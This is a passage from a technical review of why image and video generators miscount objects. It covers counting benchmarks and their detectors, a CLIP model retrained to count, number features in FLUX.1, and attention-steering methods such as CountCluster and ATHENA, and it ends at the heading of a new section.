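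As a check, the team computed a simpler score that counts every detection above 0.5 as one whole object. Most values rose a little (CountGen's from 0.692 to 0.722 in the lowest range), but the collapse remained. The choice of detector made a bigger difference. Using any one of the three detectors alone shifted the overall score by at least 0.10, far more than the gap between SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev].

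Three people also counted the objects in each of 14,400 pictures. They agreed well for requests of up to 25 objects, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa fell to 0.58 for 26 to 50 objects and 0.33 for 76 to 100, with no separate figure for 51 to 75. The correlation between detectors and people was above 0.80 for up to 50 objects and about 0.40 for 76 to 100. A high correlation does not rule out a steady bias, since detectors that always found two thirds of the objects would correlate perfectly with people. The low figures for 76 to 100 are a clear reason for caution, and Wadhwa and colleagues treat everything above 50 as a stress test instead of a precise measurement.

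### GenEval and its ageing detector

Small counts are easier to check, but automatic scores can be wrong there too. The standard example is *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which includes 80 counting prompts such as "a photo of three apples", each asking for two, three or four objects. It counts the objects with Mask2Former, a detector trained on 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of photographs.

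At its usual confidence threshold of 0.3, the detector found too many objects in pictures with several of the same kind. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for the counting prompts improved its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.65. The detector still made some errors, such as sometimes merging overlapping objects of the same kind into one. Across all of GenEval's tasks, the automatic evaluation agreed with people 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between people.

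GenEval's automatic score agrees less well with human judgment for recent image models than for those of 2023. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 new human judgments on pictures by eight models. The two scores were close for SDXL (53.5% from GenEval and 56.6% from people) but far apart for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (75.4% and 93.1%). People placed the Gemini model narrowly first, while GenEval placed it below two open models, Qwen-Image and Bagel. Some of the apparent errors in recent models' GenEval results are therefore mistakes by the detector. *SANEval* (2026), which proposes a competing test, also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between GenEval's scores and human ratings of 500 pictures, though the correlation for its own score was only 0.22.

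These figures cover all of GenEval's tasks, but *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) gives one for counting alone. EPIC is a program that checks a picture against the prompt and then edits or redraws it. On the counting prompts, GenEval marked 41 of EPIC's pictures wrong, but GPT-5.5 judged 35 of them to be correct. In one of those 35, GenEval's detector had found only two of three apples. If the 35 are accepted as correct and GenEval's passes were all genuine, EPIC's counting score rises from 87% to about 98%.

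Mun and colleagues rechecked only the pictures that GenEval failed, so nobody knows how many wrong pictures it passed. EPIC had also used another detector, SAM 3, to decide which pictures to keep, so SAM 3 had already accepted most of the rechecked pictures. The share of false failures could be lower for pictures that no program has selected.

GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement for GenEval, uses prompts that specify two to seven objects and combine the counts with colours, materials and relations, as in "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits". Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a vision-language model to answer one question per requirement and records the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. It ranks a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time.

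Counting remains difficult on this test. Mun and colleagues report that FLUX.2 [dev] scored 96.0 for drawing the right objects and 95.1 for their attributes, but 65.5 for counts. Kamath and colleagues caution that GenEval 2 may also drift once image models change enough.

### When the counter changes the ranking

If a counter made the same mistakes with every image model, comparisons between models would still be fair. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 6,240 pictures generated by Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2 [dev]. Some were of two to four phones, chairs or traffic lights. Others showed one object with three to six parts, such as a clover with its leaflets or a dresser with its drawers. A team member labelled every picture and passed those with clearly countable objects in the right number.

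Five open multimodal models then counted 2,280 of the pictures. Each model was tested with four sets of instructions, with or without examples and with or without the option to reject a picture as uncountable. According to the human labels, Qwen-Image passed 25.4 percentage points more often than FLUX.2 [dev]. The gap was smaller for all 20 combinations of model and instructions, between 0.4 and 17.9 points.

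For a third image model, Z-Image, the team used one of the counters, Qwen3.5-4B, again with four sets of instructions. This table gives the percentage of pictures that passed.

| Image model | By human label | By the four set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 92.0 | 88.7–91.0 |
| Z-Image | 71.3 | 68.7–72.7 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 66.6 | 72.0–77.8 |

All four automatic set-ups ranked FLUX.2 [dev] above Z-Image, the reverse of the human order. The rankings differed because of the traffic-light pictures, in which FLUX.2 [dev] often put several signal heads on one pole. The labelling rules fail such pictures because it is unclear what to count, and only 16% of the model's traffic-light pictures were countable by this standard. The automatic counters mostly returned a plausible number for the uncountable pictures and passed them.

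Without the traffic lights, people also rank FLUX.2 [dev] above Z-Image, and the reversal disappears. The reversal therefore depends on a counting rule that not everyone would apply, since someone who asked for three traffic lights might be happy with three poles that carry two heads each. The narrowing of the gap between Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] depends less on traffic lights. With Qwen3.5-4B as the counter, 3 to 5 points of that narrowing remain when they are left out.

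The same effect could explain why SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] are nearly tied on NumBench. On GenEval 2, where vision-language models judged the images, SDXL averaged 50 points per requirement in tests by Kamath and colleagues, and FLUX.2 [dev] averaged 83 in tests by Mun and colleagues. But those averages cover much more than counting, and GenEval 2 stops at seven objects. The newer model may also really be no better with large numbers.

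A counter can even get the overall score nearly right while being wrong about individual pictures. Li and colleagues trained a small detector on examples of the phones, chairs and traffic lights. Its overall pass rate was only 4.6 points too high, but it was 17.5 points too low for phones, 10.8 too low for chairs and 42.2 too high for traffic lights. Its pass-or-fail results for individual pictures agreed with people's barely more than by chance (a kappa of 0.016).

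Larger models still miscount. GPT-5.5, the judge in the EPIC audit, gave the right number of leaflets for only 60% of the countable clover pictures, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 57%. But GPT-5.5 was right for 94% of the countable traffic-light pictures, and the whole objects in GenEval's prompts are closer to that case than to clover leaflets.

### Counting a crowd

Crowded scenes are hard to count even in real photographs. Li and colleagues gave four of their counters 288 real photographs with known counts. Averaged over all instructions, the counters gave the exact number for 48% of the photographs with 7 to 10 objects, 25% of those with 11 to 20, and 11% of those with 21 to 50. In the last group, they undercounted by about three objects on average. Photographs with more objects also tend to show smaller and more hidden ones, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But accuracy still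 fell as the number of objects rose when the team compared photographs of the same kind of object.

Specialised detectors do better on tidy pictures. Yue and Vance assembled clean grids with a known number of objects and ran three detectors on them. The table gives exact accuracy.

| Detector | 12 objects | 20 objects | 30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
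| OWLv2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The comparison favours SAM 3, because Yue and Vance chose these kinds of object by checking that SAM 3 could recognize them. On kinds they did not check, SAM 3 detected no objects in 16% to 23% of the grids, mostly for a few kinds that it failed to recognize. NumBench may well have the same problem with its 1,600 kinds of object. It uses Grounding DINO and an older relative of OWLv2.

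Objects in generated images are even harder to count than objects in clean grids. SAM 3 found fewer objects in generated crowds than people did, so Yue and Vance compared the image models using human counts.

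## How the number word is encoded: a retrained CLIP and numeral features in FLUX.1

Image generators may miscount because their text encoder represents the number word badly. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues tested this by retraining CLIP and then training an image generator with the retrained encoder. In *DifFRACT* (2026), Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov searched an unmodified generator, FLUX.1 [schnell], for features that represent the number word.

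### Why CLIP can ignore numbers

In each training step, CLIP processes a large batch of images with their captions, and its loss is low if each image's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions. For a photo captioned "five dogs on a beach", recognizing the dogs and the beach is nearly always enough to match it to its caption. CLIP would need to count only if the same batch also contained a caption like "four dogs on a beach", which is unlikely. Ordinary training therefore rarely penalizes CLIP for ignoring the number.

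Paiss and colleagues searched LAION-400M for images whose captions correctly stated the number of objects, and found over 158,000 for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". People tend to write "many" or "a group of" instead of counting. This fits the behaviour of ordinary CLIP, which recognizes two to four objects reasonably well but fails above that.

### Training against a wrong number

To train CLIP to use the number in a caption, the team first collected images whose captions contained a spelled-out number from "two" to "ten". They kept an image only if an object detector found that many objects of the most common kind in it. This left roughly 200,000 images, according to Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, a small replication. A program then made a false copy of each caption by swapping in another number, for example changing "five dogs" to "eight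 dogs".

Let $e_k$ be the vector of image $k$, $t_k$ the vector of its true caption and $t'_k$ the vector of the false one. The added loss over $N$ such images is

$$L_{\text{count}} = -\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(e_k\cdot t_k)}{\exp(e_k\cdot t_k)+\exp(e_k\cdot t'_k)}$$

Training minimizes the sum of this loss and CLIP's original loss. For a single image, the added loss is $\log(1+e^{d})$, where $d$ is the false caption's score minus the true caption's. Suppose an image shows five dogs, and the captions "five dogs" and "eight dogs" both score 3. The loss is then $\log 2 = 0.69$. If CLIP gets better at recognizing dogs and both scores rise to 4, the loss is still 0.69. If "five dogs" scores 4 and "eight dogs" scores 2, the loss falls to 0.13. Since the captions differ only in the number, CLIP can lower this loss only by using the number.

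The team tested the retrained CLIP on CountBench, a set of 540 images with 60 for each number from two to ten. For each image, CLIP had to choose among nine captions that differed only in the number, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The table shows the results for CLIP-B/32, a small version of CLIP.

| Training | Correct number chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 31.7 |
| More training on general images | 32.9 |
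| Checked counting images, no counting loss | 44.3 |
| Counting loss, unchecked images | 49.8 |
| Counting loss, checked images | 75.9 |

The loss and checking the captions each helped, but using both helped far more. This makes sense, because the loss trains the model on the wrong number whenever the original caption is wrong.

The method seems to need a lot of data. Mestha and colleagues had only about 2,000 counting images, with fewer than 20 for each number from seven to ten. With the original loss, their best accuracy was 25.9%, below the 27.5% they measured for CLIP without retraining. A modified loss reached 28.9%, a gain of about seven images. Because their dataset was so much smaller, these results are only weak evidence against the original result.

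### Two Imagen models

CountBench tests both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder. An image generator uses only the text encoder, so a better CountBench score does not guarantee better pictures. Paiss and colleagues found signs of a change in the text encoder as well. When they analyzed which words mattered for matching "three pumpkins" to an image, the share of "three" rose from 16% to 45%.

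The more direct test was to train two versions of Google's Imagen, one with text vectors from the ordinary CLIP-L/14 and one with text vectors from the retrained version. Each model generated 12 images for every counting prompt in DrawBench, a small collection of test prompts. A second test used 90 prompts asking for two to ten objects. The table gives exact accuracy in per cent, and the last row is calculated from the two above it.

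| Prompts | Ordinary CLIP | Retrained CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, counting | 24.1 | 40.4 |
| Second test, two to ten | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| Second test, two to six | 34.3 | 68.8 |
| Second test, seven to ten | 2.1 | 26.9 |

On DrawBench, the retrained encoder gave about 1.7 times as many correct pictures, and twice as many for two to six objects. This suggests that the vectors of ordinary CLIP lack information about number that a denoiser could use. But even with the better encoder, Imagen got about 60% of the DrawBench pictures wrong, and almost three quarters of those with seven to ten objects. The retrained CLIP may still encode larger numbers badly, since it had few examples of them, or the denoiser may fail to draw a number that it receives correctly. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

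The gain may also not come entirely from the encoder. Counting images made up about 3% of Imagen's training data, and *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* does not make clear whether the baseline model was trained on them too. If it was not, some of the improvement could come from training the denoiser on more images with correct numbers. The retrained encoder did not seem to make the pictures worse. In a comparison on ordinary captions, 52 people preferred its pictures 54.7% of the time.

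Other evidence also suggests that a better text input can help. In *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Zafar, Cohen and colleagues trained an extra prompt token for a particular number without changing the image model. They show examples in which a token trained for ten oranges also works for another kind of object.

### Are the numbers in order?

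An encoder that fails to separate neighbouring numbers could still separate small numbers from large ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, compared the vectors of 25 number words, from zero to a hundred, in nine versions of CLIP. Neighbouring numbers mostly had similar vectors. The team also measured each number's similarity to the words "fewer" and "more", and found no steady rise or fall with the number's size. "Zero" was the most similar to both. They conclude that CLIP does not understand quantity, but the test with "fewer" and "more" is rather odd, because "more" is a comparison and "hundred" is a number. There is no strong reason for their vectors to be close, even in a model that orders numbers perfectly.

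*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether text models encode numbers in order. The study gave several models the sentence "The number is n." for every number from 1 to 100 and found the direction along which the resulting vectors varied most. It then used a rank correlation, in which 1 means perfect order, to check whether the numbers lay in order along that direction. CLIP-B/32 scored 0.61, and Qwen3-4B, the language model that supplies the text vectors for FLUX.2 [klein], scored 0.90.

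CLIP's vectors can still encode the order of numbers despite the low score, which shows only that order is not the main way the vectors differ. Yue and Vance used a simple formula, fitted to other numbers, to order pairs of large numbers from the pooled CLIP vector of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the result was right 89% of the time. A denoiser could in principle learn to do the same.

### Features and attribution graphs

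Finding out what a denoiser does with the number word requires looking at the vectors inside it. FLUX.1 [schnell] is a fast relative of FLUX.1-dev that generates an image in four steps. It receives one vector per token from T5 and a pooled vector from CLIP. Each of its first 19 blocks lets text and image tokens exchange information through attention, then passes each token separately through a small network called an MLP. In these blocks, each token's vector has 3,072 numbers, most of which mean little individually.

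Mazur and colleagues therefore trained substitutes for these MLPs in the first 16 blocks. Each substitute approximates the output of one MLP by adding up a few pieces, called features, from a list of 49,152. A feature's activation is how strongly the substitute uses it for a given token. One can tell what a feature represents from where it is most active. For instance, one feature is active on the word "left" and another on reflections in water and mirrors.

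An attribution graph shows which earlier features caused a chosen feature to become active. To build one, the team runs the model on a prompt, then holds the attention weights and a few other quantities fixed at their values from that run. The remaining computation is additive, so the input to the chosen feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. If the feature for "three" has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to the chosen feature, it contributes 1. Features with negative connections subtract from the total. Repeating the calculation for the biggest contributors extends the graph back toward the prompt.

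These graphs leave out a lot. In a finished graph, earlier features account for only 46% of the input to image-side features. Another 30% comes from approximation errors, mainly the gap between the substitutes and the real MLPs. The attention weights are also fixed, so a graph can show information moving from "three" to part of the picture but not why that part attended to "three".

### What "five" activates

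On the image side, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that responds to the number of objects. It was five times as active for five apples as for one, but about equally active for three and five. So it mostly distinguishes one object from several and doesn't give the denoiser the information it needs to stop at five.

The graphs for one, three and five red apples were nearly identical on the image side but differed on the text side. The prompt for one apple activated the features for "one" and "single". The prompt for three apples mainly activated the feature for "three", with weaker activity for "two" and "several". The prompt for five apples activated features for every number from two to eight, as well as "several".

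This looks like a blurred representation of five, which could plausibly cause near misses. But the exact number may not be lost, because a later layer could still tell "five" from "six" if they activate the same features in different proportions. The graphs are also not well suited to finding a signal for exactly five, because they trace the inputs to a feature for "several objects", and any number above one should contribute to that feature.

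To test whether the number features affect the image, the team multiplied the features' activations by 30 while the model generated images from 16 prompts for five objects. They used five seeds per prompt, and one person counted the objects without knowing which features had been amplified.

| Amplified number | Mean number of objects drawn |
|---|---|
| none | 5.31 |
| three | 4.33 |
| four | 5.49 |
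| five | 6.44 |
| seven | 8.05 |

The number features clearly influence the count, and larger numbers give more objects. The result for "seven" also supports the idea of a blurred cluster. Multiplying a zero activation leaves it at zero, so the features for "seven" must already have been somewhat active when the prompt said "five".

Amplifying "five", however, moved the average away from five. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the model represents order (more or fewer) robustly but has no sharp representation of particular values. The evidence for order is stronger than the evidence against sharp values, because they amplified the numbers only by a factor of 30, which is far outside the model's normal range. If the features for "five" also carry a general sense of "many", amplifying them this much could produce too many objects even if the normal signal is fairly exact. In another of their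 experiments, which moved objects from left to right, a factor of 10 usually worked, but a factor of 30 ruined most of the pictures.

The small differences in the table are not reliable either. When a vision-language model recounted the pictures, the means shifted by up to 0.4 objects, which is more than the gap between amplifying "four" and amplifying nothing. The averages also don't show how often the image model drew exactly five objects.

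Prompts for zero objects, such as "a room without a cat", gave a different result. They activated text features for emptiness, so the model had encoded the "without" to some degree. Multiplying these features by 30 raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. Here the model seems to fail to pass the information on to the image, which may help explain why all twelve models in GeckoNum did worst on "no".

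The text side contributes mainly in the early steps. In graphs for 20 image features, it supplied 90% of the contributions at the first of the four steps and 5% at the last. Suppressing the "cat" features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. The team did not repeat this timing test with numbers.

The Imagen and FLUX experiments make a good case that the encoding of the number word is part of the problem for small counts. They don't show where the blur in FLUX.1 [schnell] begins. It could already be present in T5's vectors, or it could arise in the denoiser's text layers. If it arises in the denoiser, a better encoder might help less than it did in Imagen. The 38 later blocks, which the graphs do not cover, might sharpen the number again. Mazur and colleagues repeated some of their other experiments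 on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but not the counting experiment. All of the amplification prompts in the counting experiment asked for five objects.

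## What cross-attention does with the number, and attempts to steer it: CountSteer, CountCluster and ATHENA

In most image generators, the number word affects the picture mainly through attention, so its attention map gives some idea of where it acts. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) made such maps for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each cross-attention layer has several "heads", which compute attention in parallel with different learned weights. The team enlarged every head's map to the size of the picture and added the maps up over all heads, layers and steps. The resulting maps for nouns were fairly accurate, and their overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects was about 60% of the combined area.

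Human raters then judged how well each word's map matched the word. On a five-point scale, they rated the maps for nouns, adjectives and verbs near "good" and those for numerals closer to "fair". In one example, the numeral's map mostly highlighted the edges of the giraffes. Some of the lower ratings may reflect raters' confusion, since "three" doesn't describe a particular part of the image.

The diffuse number maps that Sun and colleagues found in the video model Wan2.1 fit this pattern. Colour is easier than number for cross-attention to handle. A position inside an apple can turn red whatever the rest of the picture contains, but whether a piece of table should become a fifth apple depends on how many apples there are already.

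In tests by Sun and colleagues, the version of Wan with 14 billion weights produced the right number of objects 53.6% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the version with 1.3 billion. They still suspect that more data and larger models may not be enough to solve the counting problem.

### Reading a count from other attention maps

Some other maps inside Wan do separate objects, and Sun and colleagues use them in a method called NUMINA. It runs the model for 20 of its 50 steps and then examines the attention heads of one middle layer. Most self-attention heads give blurry maps, but a few show clear borders between neighbouring objects. NUMINA scores each self-attention head for contrast, structure and sharp edges, and keeps the best one. For each noun, it also keeps the cross-attention head with the highest peak.

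The program divides the self-attention map into regions and keeps those that overlap enough with the noun's attention map. It counts the remaining regions to estimate the number of objects. It deletes the smallest regions if there are too many, or copies the smallest to a free spot near the others if there are too few. The model then generates the video again, while the program lowers the noun's attention in deleted regions and raises it in new ones, most strongly in the early steps.

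The team tested NUMINA on 210 prompts, each with up to three kinds of object and one to eight objects of each kind. They call this set CountBench, but it is unrelated to the CountBench for CLIP. The table gives the percentage of correct counts according to Grounding DINO, averaged over frames and kinds of object.

| Video model | Alone | Best of five seeds | More detailed prompt | NUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
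| Wan2.1-1.3B | 42.3 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 49.7 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 47.8 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 52.7 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.6 | 56.1 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 40.2 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 44.4 |

The gains are consistent but modest. With the smallest Wan model, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 60.7% for three objects and from 11.3% to 20.7% for eight. The gain reported for the best of five seeds is much smaller than one would expect if the team picked the best video separately for each prompt, unless the seed hardly affects the count in these models.

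On the smallest model, the best self-attention head gave 49.7%, compared with 43.0% for the average of all heads. So the model contains the information that separates objects, but only a few heads carry it clearly. In one failure, even the best head separated the parrots' heads from their bodies, and the program counted too many parrots. The method also raises the smallest model's time per video from 292 to 431 seconds.

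NUMINA uses an ordinary program to read the number from the prompt, compare it with the number of regions and change the noun's attention. This does not make the number word itself any more effective. NUMINA's success shows that the noun's attention influences where objects appear.

### CountSteer: does the model know that it miscounted?

In *CountSteer*, Boo, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of miscounting inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated pictures from short prompts such as "three cats", using only the numbers one to four because the model almost always failed above four. They sorted the pictures by hand until they had 200 with the right count and 200 with a wrong one. For each picture, they recorded the cross-attention queries, the vectors used to match image positions to words, during the first 10 of 50 denoising steps.

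The queries of the two groups had visibly different distributions. For each step and each block of the network, the team computed the average query vector $\mu_1$ of the correct pictures and the average $\mu_0$ of the incorrect ones. The difference $s = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the steering vector. When the model draws a new picture, the program replaces the query state $h$ by

$$h' = h + \alpha s, \qquad \alpha = 100\,\cos(s,\delta)\,\left(1-e^{-d}\right)$$

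where $\delta = \mu_1 - h$ points from the current state to the average correct one, and $d = |\delta|/|s|$ is the length of $\delta$ relative to $s$. The cosine is positive if $s$ points roughly toward the correct average and negative if it points away, in which case the program reverses the push. The last factor weakens the push when the state is already close.

The factor of 100, which the team chose by experiment, is surprisingly large. Along the direction of $s$, the state is $d\cos(s,\delta)$ lengths of $s$ away from the correct average, and the formula moves it by $100\cos(s,\delta)(1-e^{-d})$ lengths. These distances are equal when $d$ is about 100. So either the two averages are very close together compared with the variation between pictures, or the method works by pushing the state far past the correct average.

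The evidence is weak for Boo and colleagues' conclusion that the model is "implicitly aware" of whether its count is correct. Queries come from the image side, so they reflect what the model is drawing. If the incorrect pictures contained more objects or more clutter, their queries would differ for that reason alone. Mazur and colleagues found a signal of this kind in FLUX.1 [schnell], the feature that is more active for several objects than for one, and it involves no comparison with the prompt.

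The choice of pictures may add to the problem. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces the right count more often when asked for one object than for four, and *CountSteer* does not make clear whether each number appears equally often in both groups. If not, the steering vector partly points from "four" to "one". A simpler explanation for a difference so early in sampling is that some starting noise happens to suit the request better than other noise.

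A better test would keep the drawn number fixed and vary the request. For example, one could compare pictures of three cats drawn for "three cats" with pictures of three cats drawn for "four cats". We would expect some difference because the words differ. But if the same difference between correct and incorrect pictures also appeared for other numbers, it would be good evidence that the model registers a mismatch.

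The steering results are also inconclusive. With a vision-language model counting the objects, accuracy rose from 50% to 54% on what Boo and colleagues describe as 100 test images, and the mean absolute error fell from 1.125 to 0.940. (An error of 1.125 is impossible with 100 whole-number counts, so the team may have used all 200 of its held-out prompts.) With separate random seeds for the two conditions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 7 percentage points for 100 images and 5 for 200, so the 4-point gain could easily be due to chance. Steering also turned some correct images into incorrect ones.

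### CountCluster: one patch of attention per object

*CountCluster* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) works with the noun's cross-attention map instead. In its SDXL examples for "a photo of four lemons", the early maps of "lemons" already showed separate bright patches. When a map had more than four patches, the picture ended up with too many lemons, and when patches overlapped, lemons merged. The method therefore tries to give the map one separate patch for each requested object.

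For $k$ requested objects, the program rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and ignores everything below 0.3. It picks the brightest position as the first centre, then the next brightest that is at least $H/k$ away, where $H$ is the width of the map, and continues until it has $k$ centres. It then assigns each remaining position to the nearest centre, which gives $k$ clusters.

Each cluster gets a target shaped like a smooth hill:

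$$P(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{|x-\mu|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{r^2}{-2\ln 0.3}$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre and $r$ the distance from there to the edge of the cluster. The target is 1 at the centre and exactly 0.3 at the edge, so there should be one peak per cluster and no second one. With $Q_i$ as the actual attention in cluster $i$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{x} P_i(x)\,\ln\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

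The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It becomes large where the target is high and the actual attention is low. During the first 10 of 50 steps, the program uses the gradient of $L$ to adjust the latent slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. The method doesn't change the model's weights or use an object counter.

Lee and colleagues tested 19 kinds of object in numbers from two to ten, with ten seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,710 pictures. They used the model CountGD to count the objects.

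| Method | Exact accuracy (%) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 27.3 | 4.35 |
| SDXL with CountCluster | 63.3 | 0.82 |
| Without the minimum distance | 47.1 | 1.43 |
| Loss divided by $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$ | 44.3 | 1.25 |

This is a very large improvement for a method without training. With the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 41.9%. In the experiments, the minimum distance and the choice of scaling both mattered a lot. Dividing by $k$ makes the loss too small for large numbers, so the model draws too few objects.

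Accuracy was especially high for four and nine objects, which fit neatly into square grids. The minimum distance may not help much with larger numbers. Nine objects in a grid are a third of the picture's width apart, but the rule allows centres to be as close as a ninth of the width.

The gain was smaller in a second check, in which GPT-4o mini answered multiple-choice questions about the images. The share of correct answers about the number of objects rose from 72.5% for SDXL to 83.2% with CountCluster. Multiple choice is a looser test, because a near miss counts as correct if the number actually shown is not among the options. The share of correct answers about what the objects were fell slightly, from 99.8% to 98.7%. Some clocks, for example, looked like watches.

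A similar loss did much less in another study. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) uses grammar to match each number to its noun, then pulls the noun's attention toward that many separate peaks. The prompts include harder ones such as "three refrigerators and two rabbits". With Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing the count loss lowered the number score on the T2I-CompBench++ test by only 0.013, from 0.537. With Sana, a newer model, the drop was 0.005 and not statistically significant.

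Yamaki and colleagues conclude that changing attention alone is probably not enough to control the number of objects, because splitting the noun's attention doesn't guarantee that each part becomes an object. Their result suggests that CountCluster's large gain may not carry over to prompts with several kinds of object. It doesn't refute CountCluster, though, because they used different models and prompts and also applied other attention losses.

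### ATHENA: amplifying the number alone

Sepehri, Mehradfar and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, leave the attention maps alone and change the denoiser's prediction. At each early step, the denoiser makes one prediction $\epsilon$ with the original prompt, such as "a photo of six apples", and another, $\hat\epsilon$, with a control prompt that differs only in the number. The program then exaggerates the difference:

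$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon + \gamma\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$$

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but the bracket contains only the effect of changing the number. The strength $\gamma$ is 4 or 5, depending on the model. Finally, the program rescales $\tilde\epsilon$ to the length of $\epsilon$ so that the denoiser does not receive unusually large values at the next step. Suppose $\epsilon = (1, 0)$, $\hat\epsilon = (1, -0.1)$ and $\gamma = 4$. The formula gives $(1, 0.4)$, and rescaling turns this into about $(0.93, 0.37)$, which has the same length as $\epsilon$ but a different direction.

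There are three variants.

- **ATHENA-Static** uses a control prompt without a number ("a photo of apples") for the first 10 steps.
- **ATHENA-Feedback** first draws without steering for 20 steps (30 with SDXL), turns the unfinished latent into a rough picture and has Grounding DINO count the objects. If the count is right, drawing continues. If the detector finds four apples instead of six, the program starts again from the same noise, with "a photo of four apples" as the control prompt.
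- **ATHENA-Adaptive** counts once more after this second attempt. If the picture has moved from four apples to five, the push was too weak, and the program doubles $\gamma$. If it now has eight, the program halves $\gamma$. It then makes a final attempt and accepts the result.

The team tested numbers from two to ten. The table gives exact accuracy in per cent on two sets of prompts. CoCoCount-E has 648 simple prompts, and the ATHENA dataset has 360 prompts that use harder objects and often include a background, a distracting object or an arrangement.

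| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Static | Feedback | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, CoCoCount-E | 46.5 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ATHENA dataset | 39.4 | 48.9 | 52.2 | 53.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, CoCoCount-E | 44.8 | 52.9 | 59.1 | 65.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ATHENA dataset | 38.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 56.1 |
| SDXL, CoCoCount-E | 26.5 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 45.5 |
| SDXL, ATHENA dataset | 19.7 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 34.7 |

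Accuracy still falls as the requested number rises. On the simple prompts, SDXL with the adaptive variant was right close to 80% of the time for two and three objects. For larger numbers, it was right almost twice as often as SDXL without steering, whose accuracy was low. On the ATHENA dataset, the adaptive variant raised the average time per picture from 9.4 to 21.2 seconds for SDXL and from 45.5 to 72.5 seconds for FLUX.1-dev.

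The improvements of the feedback and adaptive variants are probably somewhat inflated. Sepehri and colleagues used the same detector set-up throughout, apparently including for the final scores. If so, these variants stop as soon as the detector used to score them finds the requested number of objects, even if it has miscounted. They also get up to two further attempts. The comparison doesn't include the simple alternative of generating up to three images from different noise and keeping one that passes the detector's check, which would have the same advantages. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from steering and how much from checking and trying again.

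ATHENA-Static avoids both objections because it never counts and draws only once, and it still adds 5 to 12 points. It is also the most informative about where the number gets lost, because it has no separate copy of the requested count and only strengthens the model's own response to the number word. For numbers up to ten, that response must often point in a useful direction but be too weak. This doesn't require the model to represent "six" exactly. A prompt without a number may produce a crowd, and pushing away from that prompt could help simply by producing fewer, more clearly separated objects.

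### How the three methods compare

| Method | What it changes | When | Numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountSteer | Cross-attention queries | First 10 steps | 1–4 |
| CountCluster | Latent, guided by the noun's map | First 10 steps | 2–10 |
| ATHENA | Denoiser's prediction | First 5 or 10 steps | 2–10 |

All three act early because the rough layout forms in the first steps, and objects are hard to add or remove afterwards. They differ mainly in where they get the number. CountCluster extracts it from the prompt with an ordinary program and imposes it on the noun's cross-attention map, so it could work even if the model ignored the number word. ATHENA-Static depends entirely on the model's response to that word. CountSteer uses one general direction for all numbers, which may explain why it achieves so little.

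No study compares all three methods directly, but CountCluster and ATHENA can be roughly compared by their results on SDXL. Both teams used simple prompts for two to ten objects, and plain SDXL scored about the same in both tests (27.3% and 26.5%). CountCluster reached 63.3% and ATHENA-Adaptive 45.5%, and both took a little over twice as long as plain SDXL. The two tests used different counters, but that probably doesn't explain the 18-point gap. On simple prompts, imposing the number on the attention map seems to work better than amplifying the number word.

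ATHENA has the advantage of needing no access to attention maps, and it also works with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Sepehri and colleagues argue that CountCluster does worse when objects overlap or the background is busy. This is plausible because the method requires well-separated patches, but they did not test CountCluster. Amplification seems to stop helping above ten objects. When Yue and Vance tried similar amplification in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, requests for 25 objects did not reliably produce more objects than requests for 12.

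## Correcting the image with a separate counter: Counting Guidance to D2D

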